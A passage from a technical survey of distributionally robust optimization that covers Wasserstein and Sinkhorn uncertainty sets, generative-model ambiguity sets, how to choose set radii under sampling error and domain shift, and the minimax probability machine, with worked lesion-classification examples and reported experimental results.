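For a linear classifier, the calculation reduces to a penalty on the norm of $\theta$, the weight vector. Let the score be $\theta\cdot x$, let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and take the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,\theta\cdot x)$. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $\|\theta\|_*\,d$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm used to measure $d$, so the loss rises by at most the same amount.

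If $\lambda$ is at least $\|\theta\|_*$, no move is worth its price, and each supremum is simply the example's own loss. If $\lambda$ is any smaller, a move far enough in the worst direction brings an unlimited net gain, and the bound is infinite. The best price is therefore $\|\theta\|_*$, and

$$\text{worst-case risk}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+r\,\|\theta\|_*.$$

With $\theta=(3,4)$ and $r=0.1$, the penalty is $0.1\times5=0.5$ if Euclidean distance measures the movement. If the distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the penalty is $0.1\times7=0.7$. Both penalties are standard regularizers, with strength equal to the radius of the ball.

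The same argument works for the logistic loss, but only if the inputs can range over the whole space. Sinha and colleagues note that such reductions exist only for a limited class of convex losses and costs. The penalty can also have no effect on the decision. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, leave the order-1 Wasserstein ball out of their tests on the newsvendor problem because it leads to the same stock order as ordinary optimization. The steepest slope of the newsvendor's loss in demand does not depend on the amount ordered, so the penalty is a constant.

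### An average budget or a cap on every point

A Wasserstein distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved and then takes the $p$-th root. A bound on the distance of order infinity limits the farthest move instead of the average. The choice of order makes a large difference for the ten lesions.

| Worst-case error rate | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
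| Radius 0.3 mm | 30% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Radius 0.6 mm | 44% | 30.3% | 10% |

At order 2 and radius 0.3 mm, the squared distances that the lesions move can total at most 0.9 mm². Moving the nearest lesion uses 0.25 mm², and the remaining 0.65 mm² is enough to move 65% of the probability on the next one. In the worst distribution at order 1, most examples can stay in place while a few move far. Squaring the distance makes long moves use more of the allowed total relative to short ones, and a cap on how far each example can move rules them out.

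A cap also makes the examples independent of one another, because they no longer compete for a shared budget. The worst-case risk becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|x-x_i\|\le r}\ell(\theta;x,y_i),$$

which is the objective of adversarial training. For the linear classifier, each term equals $\max(0,\,1-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i+r\|\theta\|_*)$. The penalty now sits inside the hinge, so an example far on the right side of the boundary adds nothing, whereas the order-1 penalty applies whatever the margins are. To have no errors under a cap, a classifier must keep every example more than $r$ from its boundary, so examples of different classes must be more than $2r$ apart.

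Any plan within the cap is also within the average budget of the same size, so a bound over the order-1 or order-2 ball also holds against an attacker who moves every input by up to $r$. Judging by the table, though, this bound may be very loose.

For deep networks, the maximum in each term is hard to compute. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard when the network uses ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear with a kink at zero. Practical methods therefore approximate it. The fast gradient method takes one step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The projected gradient method takes many small steps and moves the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Either method may miss the worst input, so a model that withstands both could still fail on an input found by a better search.

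### A training loop with a certificate

Sinha and colleagues avoid the hard search by fixing the price $\lambda$ instead of the radius. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from that example, use gradient steps to find an input with a high value of the loss minus $\lambda$ times the moving cost.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the loss at the new input.

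The second step is easy if the loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the penalty for moving an example is $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance. When $\lambda$ exceeds $L$, the penalty curves more sharply than the loss can, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak and gradient steps converge to it quickly. ReLU networks are not smooth, so the researchers used a smoother activation. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about as long as other adversarial methods.

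Training now determines the radius, which equals the average transport cost of the moves made in the second step. A larger penalty on these moves produces a smaller radius.

The certificate concerns the distribution $P_0$ that produced the training examples. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\lambda r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)\big]+\epsilon_n$$

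for all models, prices and radii at once, where $\epsilon_n$ is a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The certificate therefore covers the average loss on any distribution within $r$ of $P_0$, including ones with inputs that never occurred in training. It is tightest at the radius that training achieved. It gives no guarantee for an individual image, and Sinha and colleagues concede that $\epsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical use. They left it out when they plotted the certificate against measured losses. Their alternative is to apply the duality formula to a set of test examples, which bounds the loss under perturbations of those examples only.

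The first test of the method used points in the plane, where one class filled a disc of radius 1.09 and the other lay beyond radius 1.84. The disc held 70% of the points, so an adversary could do the most damage by pushing them outwards, and the robust method placed its boundary farther out than ERM did. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, every method classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under projected gradient attacks, all the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than ERM. The robust method made the fewest errors against small perturbations but did worse than other heuristics against large ones. Protecting against large perturbations requires a low penalty for moving the examples, and the second step then no longer has a single peak, so the method is also a heuristic.

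### Moving labels as well as inputs

Sinha and colleagues put an infinite penalty on label changes, which rules them out. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* uses a finite penalty $\kappa$ because its labels are unreliable. Its application is fault diagnosis in industrial machines at several sites, where operators may label the same fault differently. Each site trains on its own records and sends only model updates to a central server.

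At that price, a plan with budget $r$ can change at most a fraction $r/\kappa$ of the labels, or 5% if $r=0.1$ and $\kappa=2$.

The model is linear, with one score per class. The loss is zero if the labelled class's score exceeds every other score by at least 1, and otherwise it is the shortfall. In the dual, each example contributes its loss under the recorded label or its loss under another label minus $\kappa\lambda$, whichever is higher. The dual variable $\lambda$ must be at least the dual norm of the difference between any two classes' weights, for the same reason as in the two-class case.

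Suppose the recorded class beats its only rival by 3, so the loss is 0 under the recorded label and 4 under the other. With $\kappa=2$ and $\lambda=1$, changing the label brings a net gain of 2, and there is no gain once $\lambda$ reaches 2. Training can either raise $\lambda$, which increases the term $\lambda r$, or make the scores less extreme. A finite $\kappa$ therefore discourages confidence that would produce a very large loss if a label were wrong.

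On simulated fault data and public benchmarks, the method outperformed ERM and stochastic gradient descent in most settings when all three added random noise to their updates to protect individual records. Its advantage was largest when the noise was strong. The baselines had no uncertainty set, so the gains reflect robustness to input changes and label changes together.

### The objection that the ball contains unrealistic data

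A Wasserstein ball limits how far examples move but does not require the moved examples to be realistic. If distance is measured in pixels, a lesion photograph with faint static added is close to the original, while a photograph of the same lesion from a slightly different angle may be far away. A radius large enough to include the second image also allows heavy static and many other changes that no camera would produce. A model that must withstand all of these changes may be less accurate on realistic images. Wen and Yang (2026) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* that the approximations used to train deep networks relax the uncertainty sets, which then contain many invalid distributions and make the solution too conservative.

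When the ball is centred on an empirical distribution of $n$ examples, the worst distribution in it is supported on at most $n+1$ points, even if real data vary continuously. Wang and colleagues doubt that preparing for such a distribution protects against the right family of distributions. In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) add that a detector computed from discrete worst cases is defined only at the training points, and that finding it requires a linear programme whose size grows with $n^2$. They instead train a neural network that moves points smoothly and invertibly towards higher loss, so the same map can also be applied to new examples.

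Discreteness alone does not explain excessive caution, because blurring a discrete distribution very slightly makes it continuous but hardly changes the expected loss when the loss is continuous and bounded. Reducing caution requires changing the uncertainty set. Xu and colleagues' method keeps the Wasserstein ball, so although it makes the worst case easier to compute and use, it does not necessarily make it more plausible.

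### Sinkhorn sets

The *Sinkhorn distance* adds a charge for concentrating probability:

$$W_\varepsilon(\hat P,Q)=\inf_\gamma\left\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(z,\hat z)]+\varepsilon\,H(\gamma\mid\hat P\otimes\nu)\right\}.$$

As before, $\gamma$ is a plan that turns $\hat P$ into $Q$. $H$ is its relative entropy, which is high when the plan sends probability to a few precise destinations instead of spreading it as the reference $\nu$ does. Wang and colleagues derive the dual,

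$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda r+\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\left[\exp\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\lambda c(z,z_i)}{\lambda\varepsilon}\right]\right\}.$$

This is the Wasserstein dual with a soft maximum in place of each supremum. Every destination contributes, and those with larger values contribute more. As $\varepsilon$ falls to zero, the soft maximum approaches the ordinary supremum.

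An equivalent description links these sets to the reweighting sets. Each training example is surrounded by a cloud of possible inputs whose density relative to the reference is proportional to $e^{-c/\varepsilon}$. If the cost is half the squared distance and the reference is uniform over the whole space, each cloud is Gaussian with variance $\varepsilon$. The Sinkhorn set contains every distribution obtained by reweighting the inputs within each cloud, as long as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original clouds stays below a limit. At the smallest radius for which the set is not empty, no reweighting is possible, so in the Gaussian case the method trains on data with added Gaussian noise.

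Solving the dual requires sampling from the clouds but not searching for a worst input, so many more losses are tractable. For bounded convex losses, Wang and colleagues' algorithm needs about as many samples as ERM to reach a given accuracy. For a loss that is linear in the data, the objective is the average loss plus a norm penalty, with or without the smoothing.

In their experiments, Sinkhorn sets performed best on inventory ordering and investment portfolios. The researchers also trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network for four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and then perturbed the test data. As the perturbations grew, error rates rose more slowly for the Sinkhorn classifiers than for the ordinary, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein ones. The researchers could solve the intractable Wasserstein problems in this test only by heuristics, so part of the difference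 between the Sinkhorn and Wasserstein classifiers may come from the solver.

More recent work uses the freedom to choose the reference. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, use it to add prior knowledge when there are few samples of the noise disturbing a control system. They prove that convex programming can find the best linear control policy, even with safety constraints. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives algorithms that return both the decision and the worst-case distribution, which is useful for stress tests.

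A smooth distribution over images is not necessarily realistic. Adding Gaussian noise to a lesion photograph produces noisy copies of that photograph, not photographs of other lesions. Xu and colleagues likewise consider Sinkhorn sets better suited to low-dimensional data.

### Sets built from generative models

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, define the uncertainty set through such a model. A diffusion model gradually adds noise to real examples, trains a network to predict that noise, and generates new examples by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Let $P_\phi$ be the distribution that a model with parameters $\phi$ generates, and $J(\phi)$ its average error in predicting the noise. The set is

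$$\mathcal U=\{P_\phi : J(\phi)\le b\}$$

for some budget $b$. The 2026 paper extends this to variational autoencoders, which compress each example into a short code and reconstruct it from the code. In that case $J$ is the reconstruction error.

Limiting the error also bounds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,P_\phi)$, which is at most $J(\phi)$ plus terms that do not depend on $\phi$. The arguments of this divergence are in reversed order, so the generator may produce new inputs.

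This bound does not ensure realism. A generator that follows the training distribution 90% of the time and produces nonsense the other 10% has a divergence of at most $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. Any realism in the set comes mainly from what the network tends to generate and from starting the search at a model fitted to real data. The set also omits anything the network cannot generate. Wen and Yang show that if the network can come within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of the true worst distribution, and the budget admits that approximation, the omission lowers the worst-case loss by at most $\Gamma$ times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input.

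Training alternates between the generator and the predictor. The generator learns by reinforcement, with the predictor's loss on each generated example as its reward. A multiplier on $J$ rises when the generator exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. The predictor then trains on a new batch of generated examples. To save time, the researchers adjusted only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 steps.

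Their main test was to predict the carbon intensity of electricity from its recent values. They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024 and tested on 14 datasets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The baselines included ordinary training, standard DRO, and ordinary training with extra data from a diffusion model. Two other baselines combined generative models with older uncertainty sets. DRAGEN puts a Wasserstein ball in an autoencoder's latent space, and P-DRO uses a generative model to search a Kullback-Leibler set.

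| Method | Mean squared error, average of 14 sets | Mean squared error, worst set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative set, diffusion | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 s |
| Generative set, autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 s |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 s |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 s |
| Ordinary training with generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 s |
| Kullback-Leibler DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 s |
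| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 s |
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 s |

The diffusion set had a lower error than every baseline on all 14 test sets. Adding generated data to ordinary training, without a worst-case search, achieved 62% of the average improvement in less than a tenth of the training time, but only 26% of the improvement on the hardest set. The Wasserstein entry used an adversarial approximation, so its poor result does not show how an exact Wasserstein ball would perform. Error was lowest with a budget near $b=0.015$ and rose on both sides, because a smaller set stayed too close to the training data and a larger one included irrelevant distributions.

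Wen and Yang also measured the Wasserstein distance from the training data to each test set, but the distance predicted difficulty poorly. Queensland in 2021 was the farthest, at 0.305, yet the diffusion method's error there was only 0.0186. Queensland in 2023 was closer, at 0.203, but the error was higher, at 0.0509.

In the second test, the researchers trained image classifiers on 4,096 MNIST digits and tested them on MNIST and on USPS, a set of digits from the US Postal Service, with and without added noise or masking. Classifiers trained with the generative set, which here used an autoencoder, averaged 71.5% accuracy, against 68.3% for DRAGEN, 67.1% for Wasserstein DRO and 62.0% for ordinary training. On unaltered USPS digits, they reached 71.8%, against 60.2% for ordinary training. However, Kullback-Leibler DRO was more accurate on unaltered MNIST, and both DRAGEN and Wasserstein DRO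 were more accurate on masked MNIST.

These classifiers had one hidden layer of eight neurons and used images of only 14 by 14 pixels. None exceeded 87% accuracy on unaltered MNIST, where Sinha and colleagues' networks all reached 99%, so the advantage may not carry over to stronger models. *3D-Learning* (2026) applies the diffusion set to a different kind of problem, training a predictor on the loss from decisions based on its predictions.

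## Choosing the centre and size of the set

Every uncertainty set has a radius or budget that someone must choose. One reason to make it larger than zero is that a finite sample never exactly matches the distribution that produced it. Another is that the deployment distribution may differ from that distribution. The literature often treats both as "distributional uncertainty", but they call for different radii.

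Let $P_0$ be the distribution that produced the training examples, $\hat P$ their empirical distribution and $Q^\star$ the deployment distribution. By the triangle inequality,

$$W(\hat P, Q^\star) \;\le\; \underbrace{W(\hat P, P_0)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{W(P_0, Q^\star)}_{\text{shift}}.$$

More training data shrinks the first term towards zero but does not affect the second. If a new camera adds 0.1 mm to every lesion's diameter, a hundred million photographs from the old camera do not reduce this difference. With that many photographs, a radius chosen for sampling error is almost zero, so the ball excludes the new camera's data distribution.

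Moving the centre of the set can reduce the radius needed to cover a shift. If a clinic knows that the camera adds between 0.08 and 0.12 mm to each measurement, it can add 0.1 mm to every training measurement before drawing the ball. The remaining shift is then at most 0.02 mm instead of 0.12 mm.

### Covering the true distribution

The usual rule for sampling error is to choose a radius $\varepsilon$ for which

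$$\Pr\big(W(\hat P, P_0) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\beta,$$

with $\beta$ equal to 0.05, for example. With 95% confidence, the worst-case risk is then an upper bound on the expected loss under $P_0$, for every model at once.

*Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives a formula for such a radius when the data are bounded. For an order-1 distance and data in $d \ge 3$ dimensions, the radius shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it therefore takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 8 times in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten.

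The constants are also large. For ten inputs that each range from 0 to 1, a million examples and 95% confidence, the formula gives a radius of about 71. No two points in the cube of possible inputs are more than 3.2 apart, so the ball contains every distribution on the cube.

A sharper formula could reduce the constant but not improve the rate. For any placement of a million points in the cube, the average distance from a uniformly drawn point to the nearest of them is at least 0.21. If the true distribution is uniform, a ball around the empirical distribution of a million samples must therefore have a radius of at least 0.21, about a fifth of the range of each input, to contain the true distribution. The same argument gives a lower bound of order $n^{-1/d}$ for any distribution whose support fills some region of the space.

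### Using independence between components

Chaouach and his co-authors get a faster rate by assuming that some components of the data are independent. Suppose the ten inputs form two independent groups of five. They construct one ball for each group, and the combined set contains every product of a distribution from the first ball and a distribution from the second. The radii shrink like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving them takes 32 times the data instead of 1,024. If each ball contains its group's true distribution with probability 97.5%, the combined set contains the true joint distribution with probability 0.975², or about 95%.

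This construction also changes the centre. It pairs each observed value of the first group with each observed value of the second, so $n$ examples give $n^2$ combinations.

A set of only independent combinations is not convex, which limits the losses for which the worst case is easy to compute. A larger, convex set allows any transport plan from the same centre that keeps each component within its own movement limit. The extra distributions can make the worst case more pessimistic. Suppose two variables are each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, and each may move by 0.1 on average. The highest probability that both are 0 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the independent set and 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.45 in the convex set.

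Chaouach and colleagues tested the convex set by using 50 samples of two drones' positions to place a recharging station. Over 30 repetitions, 60% of the locations were within 0.3 of the best one, compared with 13% for an ordinary Wasserstein ball. The centre of the set probably explains the difference. The cost counted only when both drones were in the recharging area, which happened 1% of the time, so about 60% of the time, 50 samples would include no such case. But each drone was there 10% of the time, so pairing every sampled position of one drone with every sampled position of the other gives about 25 such cases among 2,500 combinations. The faster rate does not explain the difference, because the researchers fixed the movement limits in advance at 0.01 per drone and gave the ball a comparable radius.

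Independence is plausible for separate robots, but much less so for the measurements of one patient or the pixels of one photograph. If the components are dependent, the independent set excludes the true distribution no matter how much data there is.

### Covering the best classifier instead

A classifier does not depend on every detail of the class-conditional distributions, only on where one class becomes more likely than the other. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, use this to define a less demanding rule. They draw a separate ball around the training examples of each class and weight the two classes' error rates equally. Let $\mathcal S$ contain every pair of distributions for which the truly best classifier is optimal. Their *profile function* is the smallest radius at which the two balls contain such a pair:

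$$F = \inf_{(P_1,P_2)\in\mathcal S}\;\max_{k=1,2}\; W(P_k, \hat P_k).$$

Suppose the best rule is to call a lesion melanoma if it is wider than 5 mm. The training data contain benign lesions of 2, 3, 4 and 6 mm and melanomas of 4.5, 6.5, 7 and 8 mm. The 5 mm rule makes two errors on these data and a threshold of 4.25 mm makes only one, so ERM prefers the wrong threshold. If the 6 mm benign lesion is moved to 6.5 mm and the 4.5 mm melanoma to 4 mm, each coincides with a lesion of the other class. Every rule then makes at least two errors, and the 5 mm rule is among the best. One lesion in four has moved by 0.5 mm in each class, an average of 0.125 mm, so a set with that radius is large enough to contain the moved data.

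Xie and colleagues bound the profile function in the same way, by moving each example on the wrong side of the true boundary to the nearest example of the other class on that side. Only misplaced examples move, so the bound is smaller when the classes overlap less. But the distance to the nearest example still shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the bound in ten dimensions again takes 1,024 times the data. Xie and colleagues describe this as a worst-case rate that further assumptions about the distributions might improve. Chaouach and colleagues cite other sets, designed around a specific optimization problem, whose radii shrink at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. They add that the difficulty remains in applications such as control, where many problems have to be solved under the same uncertainty.

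Under the weaker requirement, the balls may exclude the true class-conditional distributions, and the worst-case risk may then be lower than the true error. DRO may also fail to choose the best classifier, because it optimizes for the pair of distributions in the balls that is hardest to tell apart.

Computing the profile function requires knowing the true boundary, so Xie and colleagues chose their radii by *cross-validation*, which means training with several radii on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. With 10 training examples per class in 100 dimensions, their classifier's error rate was 21.5%, against 25.9% for a fitted Gaussian mixture and 41.6% for a neural network. The test data came from the training distributions, so this result applies only to small samples, not to distribution shift. Ordinary cross-validation also cannot choose a radius for shift,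 because the examples it leaves out come from the same distribution as the rest.

### Past domains and held-out domains

A *domain* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera model or a year of records. Differences among past domains indicate how large a shift to expect. Suppose a clinic trains a model on one hospital's data and has data from nine others. It can measure how far each of the nine lies from the training data and use the largest distance as the radius. If the next hospital is exchangeable with those nine, so that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, the probability that it lies farther away than all of them is at most 1/10. With 19 past hospitals instead of nine, this bound falls to 5%.

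The calculation assumes that the future shift comes from the same population as the past ones, which may not hold if a hospital uses a new kind of camera. It also requires the centre to be separate from the comparison hospitals. If the clinic pools all ten hospitals' data to form the centre, those hospitals will tend to lie closer to it than a new one would. Sampling error complicates the measurement, since even two samples from the same hospital are some distance apart. A practitioner can also compare the hospitals class by class to give each class its own radius.

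A set whose radius is based on distance can still include difficult domains and exclude easier ones. For example, a ball of radius 0.25 around Wen and Yang's electricity training data would have included Queensland in 2023 but excluded Queensland in 2021, when the error was lower.

To choose the radius, a practitioner can train with several values and keep the one with the lowest loss on a *held-out domain*, whose data was not used in training. This assumes that the future shift will resemble the held-out one in kind and size. In the earlier example, classifier A errs on 10% of benign lesions and 50% of melanomas, and classifier B errs on 20% of each. If 22% of lesions in a held-out hospital are melanomas, A's error rate is 18.8% and the clinic would choose the smaller radius that produces A. If the share is 35%, A's error rate is 24% and the clinic would choose the larger radius that produces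 B. Using several held-out domains makes the choice less dependent on one hospital. The error measured on these domains tends to underestimate the error at a new hospital, because the clinic used them to select the radius.

### Expert limits on each feature

When there are no other domains to compare, experts may still know which features are likely to change. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) consider survey data, where rephrasing a question can change the answers, in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*. They train classification trees, which assign a label through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. For each feature $f$, an expert supplies a *probability of certainty* $\rho_f$, the probability that the feature's recorded value will stay the same.

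For whole-number features, the method assumes a geometric distribution, in which a change of size $k$ has probability $\rho_f(1-\rho_f)^k$. It admits a perturbation $\xi$ of the $n$ training examples if its likelihood is at least $\lambda^n$ times the likelihood of no change. Taking logarithms turns this condition into a price for each feature and a total budget:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_f \gamma_f\,|\xi_{if}| \le -n\log\lambda, \qquad \gamma_f = \log\frac{1}{1-\rho_f}.$$

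With $\lambda = 0.85$, the budget is about 0.16 per example. Changing a feature with a certainty of 0.9 by one unit in one example uses 2.30, so the whole budget allows this change in about 7% of the examples. If the certainty is 0.6, the same change uses 0.92, and the budget allows it in 18% of the examples.

These limits are stricter than the expert's own estimates. The assumed distribution changes the first feature in 10% of examples and the second in 40%, so with many examples, a typical shift drawn from that distribution lies outside the set. The certainties determine how heavily changes to each feature count relative to the others, but $\lambda$ is better understood as a tuning parameter than as a confidence level.

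Justin and his co-authors tested the trees on 12 public datasets, with 5,000 randomly shifted test sets for each combination of dataset and settings. The robust trees improved accuracy over ordinary trees by up to 12.48% on the worst test set and by up to 4.85% on average. The best results came from $\lambda$ between 0.75 and 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the median tree had no splits and gave every data point the same label.

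Without a shift, trees in the best range lost 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average, so they are worth using mainly where a shift is likely or the worst case matters most. The gains changed little when the true certainties differed from the assumed ones by up to 0.2. But all the test shifts were synthetic and came from the same family of distributions as the assumed one, so they do not show how the trees would perform under a real change in a survey.

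*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) extends the calibration to numerical features and a Wasserstein ball. The expert gives a range $\pm u_j$ and the probability $\rho_j$ that the change in feature $j$ stays within it, and the weight per unit of change becomes $-\log(1-\rho_j)/u_j$. The method assumes that changes have no preferred direction and do not affect the labels.

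If all the features are numerical, DRO minimizes the average loss plus $r\max_j|\theta_j|/\gamma_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ and $\gamma_j$ is the weight on changes in that feature. Suppose a clinic measures the width and height of each lesion, and expects a change of at most 0.5 mm with probability 0.9 for width and 0.6 for height. The weights are 4.6 and 1.8 per mm, so a coefficient on width can be 2.5 times as large as one on height for the same penalty, and the model can rely more on width, the more stable measurement.

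Sun and colleagues compared their model with a Wasserstein model that weights changes in every feature equally, using 13 datasets and 5,000 synthetic shifts for each setting. On the worst shifted test sets, their model had up to 41.70% lower *calibration error*, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Its area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was up to 48.37% higher.

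The comparison favours the new model in two ways. In the main test, the certainties used to set its penalties also generated the shifts. The older model's radius was chosen by cross-validation on unshifted data, which gives no reason to pick a radius large enough for those shifts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better radius rather than from the separate penalties.

### Moving costs learned from the loss

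Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) learn the transport cost from the training data and the loss in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*. The cost depends on a matrix that weights movement in each direction. They look for the matrix that gives the lowest worst-case loss among those for which the set still covers sampling error.

The algorithm estimates coverage by *bootstrapping*, or drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement. The initial radius is large enough for the set to contain a share $1-\beta$ of these datasets. The algorithm then solves the DRO problem, calculates how the worst-case loss changes with each entry of the matrix, and adjusts the matrix to lower this loss. It applies a penalty if the set no longer contains enough of the resampled datasets.

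In one test, Ohnemus and colleagues divided money among three assets, using 50 different true distributions of returns and drawing ten datasets from each. On average, learning the cost reduced both the worst-case risk and the risk under the true distribution, and the reductions were larger for smaller samples. When they removed the coverage constraint, the set could shrink until it excluded the true distribution. They acknowledge that bootstrapping provides no theoretical guarantee of coverage.

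The method assumes that deployment data come from the same distribution as the training data, and the penalties it learns for moving data could make a model less safe when the distribution shifts. Experts set low penalties for changes in features that are likely to vary, whereas this algorithm raises penalties in the directions where movement increases the loss most. If a lesion classifier relies heavily on colour, for instance, the algorithm may penalise colour changes so heavily that the set excludes images from a new camera that alters colour. One remedy would be to require the set to contain data from past domains as well as the resampled datasets.

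## How far apart classes must be when only means and covariances are known

A practitioner may trust a few summary statistics of each class more than any description of its full distribution. In *Minimax Probability Machine* (2001), Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues build a linear classifier from each class's mean and covariance matrix. Their uncertainty set for a class contains every distribution with that mean and covariance. This is a moment set of the older kind, with no centre or radius. The set gives an exact formula for how far apart two classes must be for a linear classifier to guarantee a given accuracy.

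### From a tail bound to a required gap

A linear classifier computes a score $a\cdot z$ for each input $z$ and compares it with a threshold $b$. Suppose one class's scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the threshold lies $d$ standard deviations above the mean. For any $t>0$, the probability that a score $Y$ reaches the threshold satisfies

$$\Pr(Y\ge m+ds)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-m+t)^2\right]}{(ds+t)^2}\;=\;\frac{s^2+t^2}{(ds+t)^2},$$

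because the ratio of squares is at least 1 whenever $Y$ reaches the threshold. The right-hand side is lowest at $t=s/d$, where it equals $1/(1+d^2)$. This is the one-sided Chebyshev bound. It cannot be improved without further assumptions, because one distribution attains it: probability $1/(1+d^2)$ at the threshold and the rest at $s/d$ below the mean.

To get at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the class right, the classifier needs $1/(1+d^2)\le 1-\alpha$, or

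$$d\;\ge\;\kappa=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Let the two classes have means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ and covariances $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$. Each mean score must lie at least $\kappa$ standard deviations from the threshold, on its own side:

$$a\cdot\bar x-b\ge\kappa\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_x a},\qquad b-a\cdot\bar y\ge\kappa\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_y a}.$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $b$:

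$$a\cdot(\bar x-\bar y)\;\ge\;\kappa\left(\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_x a}+\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_y a}\right).$$

Conversely, if this holds, some threshold satisfies both inequalities. A linear classifier therefore has worst-case accuracy $\alpha$ in each class only if the gap between the projected means is at least $\kappa$ times the sum of the projected standard deviations.

With a single measurement and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both classes, the required gap is $2\kappa\sigma$. If both classes are Gaussian, the same derivation works with $\kappa=\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

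| Accuracy | $\kappa$, any shape | Gap, any shape | Gap, both classes Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2σ | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 4σ | 1.7σ |
| 90% | 3 | 6σ | 2.6σ |
| 99% | 9.95 | 19.9σ | 4.7σ |

Since a coin toss is right half the time, a linear classifier's guarantee is worth nothing until the gap exceeds 2σ.

### What the extra separation buys

Suppose benign lesions have a mean diameter of 3 mm and melanomas 9 mm, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm, so the means are 6 standard deviations apart. A classifier labels every lesion of 6 mm or more as melanoma. If both classes are Gaussian, it misclassifies about one lesion in 740. But suppose 90% of benign lesions measure 2.67 mm and the other 10%, perhaps a rare subtype, measure 6 mm. The benign mean and standard deviation are unchanged, but the classifier labels a tenth of benign lesions as melanoma.

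The extra 3.4σ in the 90% row protects against changes like this one, which alter the shape of a class but not its mean or covariance. This protection is unnecessary if the classes are close to Gaussian, and *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines* (Maldonado, López and colleagues) adapts two variants of the method for that case. The guarantee also does not improve with more data, because a moment set, unlike a ball, never shrinks to a single distribution.

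Lanckriet and colleagues obtain the same optimal boundary with or without the Gaussian assumption, because $\kappa$ rises with $\alpha$ under either formula. The assumption changes only the predicted accuracy.

### The direction of the boundary

With several measurements, the classifier can choose the direction $a$ along which to compare the classes. The best direction solves

$$\min_a\;\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_x a}+\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_y a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\cdot(\bar x-\bar y)=1,$$

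and the largest achievable multiple, $\kappa_*$, is 1 divided by this minimum. The problem is convex, and solving it takes about as long as training a support vector machine.

Suppose the class means differ by 4 units in each of two uncorrelated measurements, whose standard deviations are 1 and 4 in both classes. Projecting onto the line between the means gives a $\kappa$ of 0.97 and a guarantee of 48.5%. Using the first measurement alone raises the guarantee to 80%, and the best direction, which puts a small weight on the second, raises it to 81%. The distance between the means is the same in all three cases, so it is a poor measure of separability unless it is compared with the spread in the same direction.

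*A Unified Robust Classification Model* (Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori, 2012) describes the solution geometrically. Each class has an ellipsoid around its mean, shaped by its covariance, and both ellipsoids grow at the same rate. They first touch at size $\kappa_*$, and the best boundary passes between them at that point.

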